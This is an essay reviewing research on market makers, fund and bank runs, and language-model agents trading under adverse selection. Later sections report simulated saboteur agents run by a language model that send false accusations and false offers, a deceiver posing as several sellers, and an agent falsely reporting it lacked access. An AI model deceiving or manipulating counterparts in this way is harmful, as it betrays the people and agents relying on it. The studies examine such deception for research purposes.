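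A market maker that suspected inside knowledge had reason to widen its spread even if the account's owner was only lucky. But the suspicion spread mostly after prices had collapsed, so it is a poor explanation for withdrawals during the crash. The lost hedges and sudden losses market makers faced in those minutes would have been enough to make them leave.

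## Learning market makers beside a better-informed rival

Records of a crash rarely show what each market maker believed or what its competitors knew, but in a simulation the experimenter decides both. In *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) simulated market makers that compete with an informed rival. Theory suggests that they should quote wider spreads or leave. The simulated market makers could not leave, and their spreads hardly changed as the rival's information improved from nearly worthless to perfect.

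### The simulated market

The main experiment has three market makers, one informed and two uninformed, and lasts 200 steps. A hidden state favours either buyers or sellers, and it carries over from one step to the next with probability 80%. When it favours buyers, an average of 2.5 buy orders and 0.9 sell orders arrive per step. When it favours sellers, the averages are reversed. The price then moves by half the difference between buy and sell orders, plus random noise, so it rises by about 0.78 per step while the state favours buyers. A market maker that fills a buy order in that state has probably sold too cheaply, which makes the buy orders toxic flow, while the sell orders are harmless.

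At each step the informed maker receives a private signal about the state. The experimenters varied the signal's precision, the probability that it is correct, from 0.55 to 1.0. All the makers then simultaneously post a bid and an ask, each at one of ten distances from the current price, between 0.1 and 2.0. Quotes are public, but inventories are private.

The best price does not always win the customer. A quote at distance d from the current price has the weight

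e^(−1.5d),

and each order goes to one of the available quotes at random, in proportion to these weights. Moving a quote 0.2 closer to the price raises its weight by 35%. Each maker can fill one buy order and one sell order per step. The makers also compete with background liquidity, a quote at distance 0.67 that represents other participants who follow simple rules. In the basic version this quote never moves.

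The makers learn by independent reinforcement learning, in which each has its own program and the programs share nothing during training. The reward is the distance earned on each trade, plus gains or losses on inventory, minus a penalty for large holdings. Each program receives its rivals' recent quotes and a score of how often each rival's quotes leaned the way the price then moved. Oberle and colleagues trained ten separate groups of makers at each precision, for 10 million steps each. For a market with a single maker, they also calculated the exact best strategy, and their learning program earned 94% to 96% as much.

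### Stable spreads and unequal profits

A maker's spread in this experiment is the gap between its own bid and its own ask.

| Precision of the informed maker's signal | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed maker's spread | 2.564 | 2.544 | 2.447 | 2.290 |
| Uninformed makers' spread | 2.616 | 2.619 | 2.611 | 2.586 |
| Informed maker's payoff per episode | 46.9 | 51.6 | 66.0 | 94.5 |
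| Uninformed makers' payoff per episode | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 39.3 |

The uninformed makers' spread stays near 2.6 throughout. Failing to find a significant change would be weak evidence that nothing changed, so Oberle and colleagues decided in advance that a change of up to about 0.1, or 4% of the spread, would count as negligible. They then showed that the uninformed makers' response lay within that margin. The informed maker's response did not, so the experiment could detect a change when there was one.

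The informed maker's payoff doubles, while each uninformed maker loses only about 6, so most of the gain does not come from the uninformed makers. At the lowest precision, the informed maker sells 0.217 more units per step when the price is about to rise than when it is about to fall. With perfect information, this excess drops to 0.005. The uninformed makers' excess barely changes, from 0.215 to 0.222, because the background liquidity takes most of the toxic orders that the informed maker avoids.

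### Why the makers tilt their quotes

An informed rival affects its competitors in two opposing ways. It avoids toxic orders and so may leave more of them to the others, which under the break-even rule is a reason to quote wider. Oberle and colleagues call this the protective force. But the rival also quotes more tightly, so the others lose more customers for each increase in width. This competitive force is a reason to quote tighter.

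The uninformed makers can also tilt their quotes, which protects them with less loss of harmless orders. Suppose a maker normally quotes 1.3 on either side of the price and now expects the price to rise. It can move its bid to 1.1 below the price and its ask to 1.5 above. Its spread is still 2.6, but its weight in the competition for toxic buy orders falls by 26%, and its weight for harmless sell orders rises by 35%. If it instead moved both quotes 0.2 further out, its weight for harmless sell orders would also fall by 26%.

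The uninformed makers can't see the hidden state, but they can see which way the rival tilted its last quotes, and the state usually persists. As the rival's precision rose from 0.55 to 1.0, the correlation between the uninformed makers' tilt and the state rose from about 0.05 to 0.24, while the correlation for the rival's own tilt rose from 0.06 to 0.81.

To measure each defence's value, Oberle and colleagues replaced one uninformed market maker with simple rules, while the rival had perfect information. A rule that always quoted 1.58 on both sides earned 24.2 less than the learned strategy. Widening the quotes whenever competitors' quotes leaned strongly one way reduced the shortfall to 18.2, and following the direction of their lean reduced it to 4.5.

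For a maker that could do neither, the best constant quote rises from 1.58 to the top of the permitted range as the rival's information improves. A very simple quoting program might therefore retreat as far as its rules allow when it faces an informed rival, even though a more flexible one has no need to.

### Changes to the market

Oberle and colleagues changed the basic version's passive background liquidity and its random allocation of orders, because the flat spread might have depended on either. They also tried two and four makers and let makers fill three or five orders per side. The uninformed makers' spread did not increase significantly with the rival's precision in any version. With two makers it was again almost flat, but five training runs were too few for the result to pass the strict test.

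When the background liquidity had a quarter of its usual weight, the uninformed makers tightened their quotes by 0.11 as the rival's information improved. With less background competition, the makers were mainly competing with one another for customers, and they followed the rival's tighter quotes.

In another version, the background quote widened in response to its own recent losses. With full repricing, the quote settled about 2.0 from the price, three times its usual distance, and absorbed fewer toxic orders. The protective force was then measurable, as the uninformed makers' excess of toxic sales rose from 0.315 to 0.346 when the rival's precision increased. Yet their spread went from 2.894 to 2.874. With half the repricing, the spread fell from 2.802 to 2.739, but the training runs varied too much to establish a trend.

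Oberle and colleagues retrained the makers in the half-repricing version without letting them see their rivals' quotes. These makers quoted wider on average, and their spread did not tighten as the rival became better informed. The comparison is evidence that one market maker's quotes can influence another's, which trading records seldom establish. But here tighter quotes by one maker lead others to tighten theirs, which is the opposite of a cascade of withdrawal.

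Finally, they introduced price-time priority, under which each order goes to the best available price. Ties are broken at random as a substitute for order of arrival. A maker that quotes a wider spread therefore loses its place to every maker with a better price. The uninformed makers' spread again fell slightly, by about 0.05 over the whole range of precision, which was within the margin.

These variations also show that the remaining makers earn more when other liquidity retreats. Cutting the background weight from twice the usual level to a quarter of the usual level raised the uninformed makers' spread from about 2.5 to 2.9 and their payoff from 25.5 to 86.4. Customers paid more, but the makers had a stronger reason to stay. In Aldridge's model of a herd, by contrast, departures make staying less profitable.

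### Could the makers have withdrawn?

Every maker must post both a bid and an ask at every step unless it reaches an inventory limit. A maker that holds 10 units stops bidding until it has sold some, and one that is 10 units short stops offering. No maker can decline to quote because it distrusts a rival, so the experiment could not have produced an exit.

The makers could still have partly withdrawn by quoting at a greater distance. With a perfectly informed rival, an uninformed maker at its average distance of 1.3 has about a 17% chance of receiving the first order to arrive on a given side. At the maximum distance of 2.0, its chance would be about 7%. On average the makers used little of this range, so the limit on quotes does not explain why their spreads stayed flat.

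Leaving would not have been profitable either, because an uninformed maker still earned 39.3 per episode against a perfectly informed rival and would have earned nothing by staying out. But the simulation protects this profit by fixing the total amount of toxic flow and keeping the customer arrival rate the same however wide the quotes are. It therefore lacks the feedback from departing customers that can close a market in the Glosten-Milgrom setting.

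Toxic trades also cost the maker fairly little here, because the reward leaves out the price move in the same step as the trade. With the experiment's numbers, a maker that sells a unit while the state favours buyers, and does not buy it back, loses about 1.2 on average from later price rises. It earned about 1.3 on the sale, so a typical toxic trade roughly breaks even. If the omitted move counted in full, the loss would be nearly 2.0. Oberle and colleagues argue that the omission cannot create or hide a response to the rival's precision, because it is the same at every precision. But it does make staying in the market more attractive.

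The learned strategies are not a full equilibrium, in which no maker could gain by changing only its own strategy. Retraining one uninformed maker from its existing strategy produced no improvement. But a maker that had first trained without seeing its rivals' quotes earned 12 to 25 more per episode than the one it replaced, mostly by holding less inventory. The replacement's spread also did not widen with the rival's precision, so this result weakens the claim that the makers play well more than the finding about spreads.

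A larger limitation is that the experiment compares markets that have already adapted, because each group of makers trained for millions of steps against a rival whose precision never changed. Suspicion would be most likely to spread earlier, while it was new and the makers had not yet learned how well informed the rival was.

An average spread can also hide a withdrawal on one side. If every maker moved its bid away from the price and its ask closer, spreads would look normal while sellers struggled to find a buyer. The uninformed makers in the simulation tilted their quotes in a similar way, but only mildly.

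The experiment is therefore good evidence that an informed rival does not always make other market makers widen their spreads, but much weaker evidence that they would stay if they were free to leave.

### Dealers who do become cautious

Calcagno and Lovo (2006), in *Bid-Ask Price Competition with Asymmetric Information between Market-Makers*, reach a less reassuring conclusion. In their model, one dealer knows what an asset is worth, and the other dealers know which one is informed. The customers have no private information. In each round, one customer buys and one sells, each at the best available price.

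Suppose the asset is worth 110 or 90 with equal chance and only one round remains. If no dealer had private information, competition would push both the bid and the ask to 100. With an informed rival, a dealer that sells at 102 may have made the sale because the rival knew the asset was worth 110 and so did not offer a lower price. Winning offers are therefore disproportionately the mistaken ones, a problem known as the winner's curse.

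In the model's solution, the uninformed dealers choose their quotes partly at random so that the informed dealer cannot simply undercut them. Half the time they ask 110, a price at which they cannot lose. The rest of the time they ask between 100 and 110, and their overall average ask is about 106.9. Their bids mirror their asks and average about 93.1. The informed dealer earns 10 per round on average, and the uninformed dealers earn nothing. Even a small cost of quoting would give them a reason to stay out some of the time.

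When several rounds remain, the informed dealer may bluff. If it knows the asset is worth 110, it might offer to sell at a low price so that the others lower their estimates and it can buy more cheaply later. As the public announcement of the value approaches, the dealer has less time to profit from a bluff, and its quotes reveal more. The uninformed dealers respond more cautiously, and in the paper's numerical example the expected gap between the best bid and the best ask widens.

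The uninformed dealers in this model follow the informed dealer's earlier quotes, much as the learning makers do, but they have to allow for bluffs. In the simulation, the hidden state changes often, so the rival has less time to profit from a bluff, which may be one reason copying it works so well.

The two results probably differ because Oberle and colleagues' market makers have profits to absorb some extra toxic flow, while Calcagno and Lovo's uninformed dealers start with none. Oberle and colleagues' test of price-time priority suggests that the rule giving each customer to the best quote does not explain the difference. Background liquidity and the makers' concern about inventory may also matter, and nobody has yet separated these effects.

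### Informed customers and market makers' profits

*Market Making with Fads, Informed, and Uninformed Traders* (Barucci, Mathieu and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2025) models one market maker in an asset whose price temporarily departs from its underlying value. Informed customers recognise these departures, or fads. When the share of informed customers rises and the expected number of arriving customers stays the same, the market maker's spread widens and its performance falls. The loss is small. For a market maker that ignores fads, average performance drops from 21.34 with no informed customers to 21.01 when all are informed.

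In a simulation with several learning market makers, profits instead generally rose with the share of customer demand that was informed (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026, *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*). The makers' quotes and the customers' orders determined the price, which could drift away from the asset's underlying value. When volatility was low, the combined average profit of four types of market maker was −1.2 with 1% of demand informed, 9.9 with 10%, and 14.9 with 90%, then fell to 12.5 when all demand was informed. With higher volatility, the trend was still upward but much less regular.

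This happens because informed customers correct a wrong price as they profit from it. When there are few of them, a wrong price can last long enough for market makers to build up large positions, which lose money when the price reverses. Having more informed customers keeps the errors small and makes inventories easier to manage. Some of the gain may also come from additional volume, because market makers in this simulation receive a rebate on each trade and informed customers arrive more often when the price is wrong.

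These market makers could choose not to post a new order, an option that Oberle's makers lacked. Even so, their average spreads were almost unrelated to the informed share, and the quantities they offered had no consistent relation to it. This is some evidence against a general retreat from informed customers. But the programs could not choose to cancel existing orders, which fixed rules handled, so the simulation leaves out the quickest way to withdraw in a crisis.

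*When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets the probability of informed arrivals at 80%, well above the roughly 18% at which trade stopped in the illustration based on Glosten and Milgrom. Its ten learning dealers keep quoting because each must choose a half-spread between 1 and 7 ticks (the smallest price steps), and the same quantity of customer orders arrives in every round. Since neither dealers nor customers can leave, the simulation cannot show at what point the market would break down.

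Wu and colleagues study a different problem: a wide quote may reflect either real risk or a comfortable profit margin. They tested a rule that sends more orders to the dealers with tighter quotes when recent prices have been calm. Compared with the same interventions at random times, the rule lowered customers' costs by an average of 0.040 ticks in low-risk periods but raised them in high-risk periods. A trading venue that treats every wide quote as profiteering could therefore penalise dealers for protecting themselves against real risk.

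Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, find that learning market makers adapt to adverse selection but charge more than the competitive price. Other things equal, this extra margin is larger when there is no adverse selection, so a wide spread is poor evidence that a learning program has detected informed customers. Spreads also respond more strongly to an increase in adverse selection than to a decrease. If trading programs in real markets behave the same way, a temporary rise in informed trading could leave spreads wider than before.

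## AI investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Most of the learning market makers described so far could not leave their market. In *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave AI investors a simpler decision. Each investor holds one share in a mutual fund and must either redeem it for cash now or keep it until the fund's investments pay out. Investors cannot redeem part of a share or ask for a better price, so withdrawing always means leaving the fund.

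### Why leaving pays more when others leave

The fund has 50 investors. Thirty are free to redeem, and the other 20 always stay. Anyone who redeems receives 1. To raise that money in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who remain bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays eventually receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how well the fund's investments do. At θ = 0.60 the payoffs are as follows.

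| Other investors who leave | 0 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from staying | 1.200 | 1.125 | 1.016 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.786 |
| Payoff from leaving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Staying pays more if fewer than 20 others leave, the two choices pay the same if exactly 20 leave, and leaving pays more if more than 20 leave. An investor that expects more than 20 others to leave should therefore redeem even if it knows the fund is sound, and its exit lowers the payoff of everyone who remains.

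If θ is below 0.50, an investor should leave whatever the others do. Above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), it should stay even if all 29 others leave. Between these values there are two equilibria, one in which all 30 stay and one in which all 30 leave, because no investor could gain by switching alone. The size of this range depends heavily on the cost of selling assets. If the fund had to sell only 1.05 of assets to raise 1, the upper limit would fall to 0.54, and if it had to sell 1.35, the limit would rise to 0.97.

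### Runs that need no bad news

The fund game derives from a model of banks. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) model a bank whose depositors can withdraw at any time, but which invests their money in projects that pay well only if they run to completion. Suppose each 1 invested grows to 2 if left to the end but returns only 1 if the bank needs it early, and the bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the quarter of depositors who need cash withdraw, the rest later receive 1.83 each. But if more than 60% withdraw, those who wait get less than 1.25, and if everybody tries to withdraw, the money runs out after the bank has paid 80% of them. Even depositors who don't need cash early should therefore withdraw if they expect a run.

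In this model a shift in expectations is enough to start a run, and Diamond and Dybvig note that the shift could depend on almost anything. A false rumour about a better-informed depositor would be enough, but so would a rumour about something else.

They also show how a bank can remove the reason to run. In the example, it could announce that it will stop paying once a quarter of deposits have been withdrawn. Patient depositors would then know their 1.83 was safe. The trading halts that sellers rushed to beat offered no such protection to people who waited. Suspension works less well when the bank can't predict how many depositors will really need cash, and government deposit insurance can then do better.

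Diamond and Dybvig do not say which equilibrium to expect. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, obtain a single equilibrium by giving each depositor a slightly different private estimate of the bank's prospects. This produces one cut-off, as private loss limits do in Morris and Shin's model, and depositors whose estimates fall below it run. The runs are still panics, because many of those who run would have stayed had they expected others to stay. A bank that promises more to early withdrawers is more likely to suffer a run. In the fund game, the same reasoning puts the cut-off at a θ of about 0.57.

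### The learners and the language models

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first uses Q-learning, which keeps a score for each action in each situation and moves that score towards the payoff each time the program tries the action. The program usually picks the action with the higher score, but early in training it often picks one at random. Thirty of these learners played the game 500,000 times in each of 25 separate training runs. They were not given the payoff formula.

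The second kind is a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Thirty copies received the same written description of the payoffs, and each made one decision without training or contact with the others. The researchers set the model's randomness to the minimum and repeated the exercise three times.

In some treatments the fund could default, so θ became the probability that it paid anything to investors who stayed. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor that cares only about averages should behave as before. In other treatments, each investor saw a private estimate of θ, which could be wrong by up to 0.01 or 0.05, instead of θ itself.

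| Treatment | Benchmark | Q-learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default | All leave below 0.50, none above 0.76, either outcome between | All leave below 0.56, none above | As in the benchmark outside the middle range, but only some leave within it |
| θ known, default possible | Same as without default | Nearly all leave until θ is around 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
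| Estimates within 0.01, no default | All leave below about 0.56, none above about 0.58 | Close to the benchmark | Close to the benchmark |
| Estimates within 0.05, no default | Share leaving falls from 100% at 0.52 to zero at 0.62 | More leave than in the benchmark | Close to the benchmark |

When no other investor could redeem and there was no risk of default, an investor of either kind switched from leaving to staying at about 0.50, the correct point. Both kinds could therefore solve the problem when they did not have to consider other investors.

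The learners' cut-off of 0.56 in the first treatment is the point at which an investor should be indifferent between staying and leaving if it expects each of the others to be equally likely to do either.

### Why the learners left a sound fund

At θ = 0.80, staying is the better choice whatever the others do. Even when the fund can default, it pays 1.60 on average if nobody else leaves and 1.05 if all 29 others do. The learners nevertheless ended up redeeming, because of how they update their scores:

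new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff.

Suppose the score for staying is 1.60. Each default pays zero and cuts the score by a tenth, so five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Any particular five rounds have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all ending in default, but training is long enough for such streaks to occur. The learner then redeems, and it gets the good payoffs that would correct its score only when it experiments at random, which it does less and less often. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

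Two further tests support this explanation. In one, a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return held constant. The learners then stopped redeeming at a θ about 20 percentage points lower, and no longer left when staying was clearly better. In the other, learners that gave less weight to each new payoff took longer to turn away from the fund.

AI investors can redeem too often even without a cascade. In the June 2025 draft of the paper, Anand and colleagues found that a single learner, with no other investors to consider, also redeemed far too often when the fund could default. Because a default hurts everyone who stayed, many learners can learn to leave at the same time without influencing one another. But exits can make the problem worse. Once the other 29 investors have left, the score for staying is only about 1.05, and a single default is enough to push it below 1.

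The noisy private estimates give better evidence that one learner's exit affects another. Learners with low estimates redeem, which reduces what the others earn by staying and leads them to lower their own scores. The exits do not spread to everyone, though, and the learners remain split between redeeming and staying.

### Why identical language models disagreed

The language models made few arithmetic mistakes. Their written reasoning usually included the number of exits at which leaving becomes better, and this number matched the correct figure at almost every θ. At θ = 0.55, the copies' average was 13.6, and the correct value was 13.3.

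The copies disagreed about what the others would do. The researchers used a second language model to sort the copies' written reasoning at θ = 0.55. Some copies expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all, and they stayed. Others expected everyone to play safe, assumed that each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave, or considered only the worst case, and they all left. Each approach is defensible. For example, an investor that thinks each of the 29 others is equally likely to stay or leave would earn about 0.99 on average by staying, slightly less than the 1 it could get by leaving.

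Such a split is costly for the investors who stay. If 16 others leave at θ = 0.55, each investor who stays receives 0.97. In a repeated game, those who stayed would have a reason to leave next time, and a cascade might follow, but these copies decided only once.

Private estimates made the copies' reasoning more alike. In one round at θ = 0.55, with estimates that could be wrong by up to 0.05, all 30 copies assumed that the others would follow a cut-off rule. Because their estimates differed, 16 left and 14 stayed. That was fewer exits than the average of about 22 given by the benchmark formula at this point.

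When the researchers removed the story about a fund and described the same payoffs in neutral terms, fewer copies left. They suspect that financial wording brings out a caution that the model acquired in training. Behavior also differed between models. In the 2025 draft, redemptions by OpenAI's o3-mini fell almost in a single step as θ rose, whereas redemptions by GPT-4o-mini fell more gradually if its instructions included a summary of the previous round. Poor coordination may therefore be a trait of R1 rather than of language models in general.

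### Leaving without suspicion

No investor in the fund is better informed in the sense used here. When θ is known, every investor knows it. With private estimates, each investor knows something the others don't, but all the estimates are equally accurate, and no investor has reason to think another's is better. The experiment is therefore evidence about how withdrawal might spread, but not about whether suspicion would start it.

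Even the evidence that withdrawals spread is indirect, because all the investors choose at the same moment and nobody can respond to an exit that has already happened. The language models leave because they predict that others will, and the learners leave because of payoffs in earlier rounds. The fund also pays 1 to everyone who redeems, whereas a market maker that suspected its customers were better informed would offer them worse terms.

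Goldstein and Pauzner point to models that bear more closely on suspicion, such as Chari and Jagannathan (1988), in which some depositors know more about the bank than others and the uninformed take withdrawals as a sign that it is in trouble. An experiment could test for this in AI investors by telling only some of them θ, letting them decide in turn and making asset sales costless. Exits would then not harm those who stay, so an investor that left after seeing others leave would probably be treating their exits as bad news.

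### Language models in bank runs

Two other 2026 studies let language models see earlier withdrawals, though neither repeats the fund experiment. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), copies of GPT-4.1-mini stand in for human depositors. Each sees the bank's condition, the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round and messages from its neighbours in a social network modelled on Twitter activity around the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

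When a bank's finances were the same, more connections among its depositors made runs more likely and faster. Because the researchers changed the connections directly, this is fairly direct evidence that depositors influence one another. It doesn't show whether they left because they thought their neighbours knew something or because they feared being the last to withdraw. Deposit insurance reduced withdrawals, but 35% of insured depositors still withdrew, compared with 81% of uninsured ones.

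Before running these simulations, Rajan and Ruaño compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment. Both the model and the people moved towards a safer bank as the risk of a run increased, but the model's choices varied less.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven newer models in September 2026. Fifteen copies of the same model each hold a deposit in a bank for up to 12 rounds. A deposit pays 1 if the depositor withdraws it and 1.114 if it stays to the end and the bank survives. The bank must sell assets at 0.85 to meet most withdrawals. It fails once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units, and those who stayed then receive roughly 0.84 each. A depositor that could decide only once should withdraw if it thought the chance of failure was above about 40%.

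Each model played five times under each of four conditions. In the baseline, depositors could not communicate or make commitments. In the other three, they could accept payment from the bank for promising to stay, sign an unpaid agreement that the bank proposed, or form a coalition whose members locked in their deposits.

| Model | Surviving banks out of 5, baseline | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Depositor coalition |
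|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the baseline, 27 of the 35 banks (77%) failed, although every bank would have survived if its depositors had stayed. The differences between models are hard to interpret with only five runs each. DeepSeek's model, whose banks never failed, also ran at a low reasoning setting because its longer reasoning often did not finish.

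The bank can pay out at most 3.75 units per round, so it cannot fail before the third round. Depositors in every failed bank could therefore see earlier withdrawals before making their last decisions. But the instructions encouraged them to react, with a reminder that heavy redemptions "may indicate elevated risk". The depositors already knew the bank's cash, assets and debts, and none knew more than the others about the quality of its investments, so they could learn little about that quality from withdrawals.

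Coalitions provide the clearest sign that the depositors were responding to one another. In the baseline, depositors' average reported chance of withdrawing rose towards 53% over the game. When coalitions were allowed, depositors who had not joined one reported a chance of only about 20%. Coalition members' deposits were locked, which gave everyone else less reason to run. But members also received more information and could vote to share some of it with outsiders, so the locked deposits may not explain the whole difference.

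Paying depositors to stay helped less than the unpaid arrangements. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the cost of the payments, which the bank had to count among its debts. The bank therefore made fewer offers and locked in fewer deposits. Early commitments also mattered. Across the bank-run game and a similar game about renewing loans, 82% of the trials in which participants committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds ended well, compared with 37% of those in which they committed 10% or less.

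## Language-model agents trading among saboteurs

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which traders, unlike the depositors in Fu and colleagues' bank runs, have better-informed counterparts to fear. Some traders are saboteurs, which take other traders' goods and deliver nothing in return. A saboteur is better informed than its partners because they don't know that it will cheat.

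### A market that depends on trade

Eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of a good it needs. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each good it needs gains 4 points overall, while an agent that never trades can't gain any points. There is no money. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Each agent can trade only with its seven to nine neighbours, and it sees a record of how past partners behaved. Agents can also send private messages to neighbours and post messages to everyone. Their instructions are to care only about their own score.

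The first 50 rounds had no saboteurs. Ng and Shen added four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of 34 agents. The saboteurs followed a fixed program and always cheated. Ng and Shen ran the market eight times, once with communication only and once with each of seven added rules. The scores below are the honest agents' average points per round, added up over 50 rounds.

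| Added rule | No saboteurs | 4 saboteurs | 8 saboteurs | 16 saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (communication only) | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 |
| Neutral mediator | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 |
| Agents can drop and add neighbours | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 |
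| Paid complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 |

With communication only, the honest agents' score fell by 11%, far from a collapse, as saboteurs grew to nearly half of the population. The scores alone don't show whether honest agents traded less or lost more goods to cheats.

The payoffs help explain why the market survived. A trader that makes a unit and offers it for one it needs gains 2 if the partner delivers and loses 1 if the partner cheats, so the offer is worthwhile unless the chance of cheating exceeds two thirds. Even with 16 saboteurs among the 33 other agents, a trader that chose partners at random would gain about 0.5 per exchange. The chance of cheating therefore never reached the breakdown threshold, and agents that had records of who had cheated before could do better than choose at random.

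Ng and Shen also deliberately discouraged withdrawal. A fifth of every agent's stock spoiled each round, which they say forced agents to keep trading. The regulator warned, fined and eventually suspended agents that produced too little or completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, as well as those that cheated too often.

### Safe exchange and binding contracts

The mediator is part of the simulation software and charges nothing. Before trading begins, the agents propose and vote on rules for the mediator. For each trade, the two sides decide separately whether to use it. If both do, the mediator carries out the exchange and neither side can cheat. If only one does, the chosen rule determines what happens, for example by cancelling the deal.

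Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating. But the programmed saboteurs could not be deterred, so unless these results exclude their trades, honest agents must have stopped trading with them directly, withdrawing only from agents they suspected.

The market with the mediator did better in every phase, even as the number of saboteurs grew. But it was already ahead before the first saboteur arrived, and no run lasted 200 rounds without saboteurs, so the rise from 359 to 407 may partly reflect practice. The number of trades is a poor measure of how well this market works. With the mediator, agents completed 8,330 trades, a third fewer than the 12,563 with communication only, yet honest agents scored 29% more.

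Contracts reduced trade much further, to 2,717 deals. A contract commits both sides to deliver, and a side that breaks it pays the other 6 points, twice the value of a unit. According to Ng and Shen, agents saw the penalty as a risk they could avoid by trading without a contract. Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, agents broke 708, which made others less willing to sign. Each deal also took separate steps to propose, review, sign and deliver, and agents could refuse at each one. Honest agents faced the same penalty and extra steps, although they would have delivered without a contract.

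Rejections and breaches can explain only part of the fall in trade. Agents drew up only 4,817 contracts, so even if they had signed and honoured them all, contracts would have replaced less than 40% of the trade in the communication-only market. The reason they also made so few direct trades is less clear. Honest agents' total score was only 7% lower than with communication only, so the remaining deals must have been worth far more on average. The agents did withdraw in the sense that they traded less, but they seem to have feared owing a penalty at least as much as they feared their partners.

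A guarantee may work better if only the seller puts money at risk. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which GPT-4o controls both buyers and sellers. A seller can back its description of a product with a deposit, which goes to the buyer, minus a small fee, if the description proves false. The deposit costs an honest seller nothing, but a dishonest seller can lose more than it earned on the sale. These guarantees reduced deception compared with a market that relied on reputation alone.

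### Accusations that nobody could check

Ng and Shen next let DeepSeek-V3 control what the saboteurs said. They tried six sets of instructions, all in the market with the mediator. Simple lies did little harm because honest agents could check them against the trading records. The most damaging saboteurs privately told honest agents that their regular partners were acting in bad faith. These messages mentioned real trades, but the accusations were about motives, which honest agents could not check against the records. The same saboteurs also made attractive offers that they would not honour, which wasted honest agents' goods and attention. Over 150 rounds, they sent 1,099 accusations and 766 false offers.

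In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 they made when the saboteurs were fixed programs. Ng and Shen attribute the fall to lost trust. If they are right, false suspicion prevented trades between agents who would both have kept their word, even though the mediator could have made those trades safe. But the accusations and the false offers arrived together, so the offers may have caused some of the fall.

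Over the whole run, honest agents scored 1,350, which was 13.3% less than the 1,556 they scored against the fixed programs. Their average score stayed positive in every round. Agents that still trusted each other could trade through the mediator, each gaining 2 points per unit. Scores dipped whenever new saboteurs arrived, then recovered within 10 to 20 rounds as honest agents learned whom to avoid.

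The structure of the market also limited the damage. Every agent started with at least three neighbours producing each good it needed, so it could replace a partner it distrusted. In the fund experiment, each investor that left reduced what the others could earn by staying. In this market, when two traders stop dealing with each other, everyone else's trades remain about as profitable as before, so the split gives others little reason to withdraw.

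Ng and Shen did not test the accusations without the mediator, so it is hard to tell how much the mediator helped. The strongest attack lowered honest agents' scores by 13.3%, but the crudest instructions for saboteurs raised them by 14.0%. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs given those crude instructions accidentally made the market more liquid. However, each condition ran only once, so both changes could be due to chance. All the agents ran on one model, and agents running on other models might be more or less suspicious.

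Honest agents in this market saw their trading records every round. Agents that aren't shown such records may not look for evidence at all. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and held private information. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a resource, the others believed it and stopped trying, so withdrawal can also spread through misplaced trust. Agents that noticed a contradiction sometimes gave up instead of investigating. One shopping agent abandoned a purchase after seeing a warehouse record that contradicted the merchant's claim to be out of stock.

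### One deceiver posing as many sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) places language-model agents in a version of Akerlof's used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 seller accounts, of which one deceiver controls three, six or nine. The deceiver advertises poor cars as better ones. Buyers vote on each purchase, and an account's reputation is the share of favourable votes among its last ten. If the reputation of one of the deceiver's accounts drops below 0.3, the deceiver replaces it with a new account that starts at 0.8. In each of 50 steps, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen offers and either bids on one or passes.

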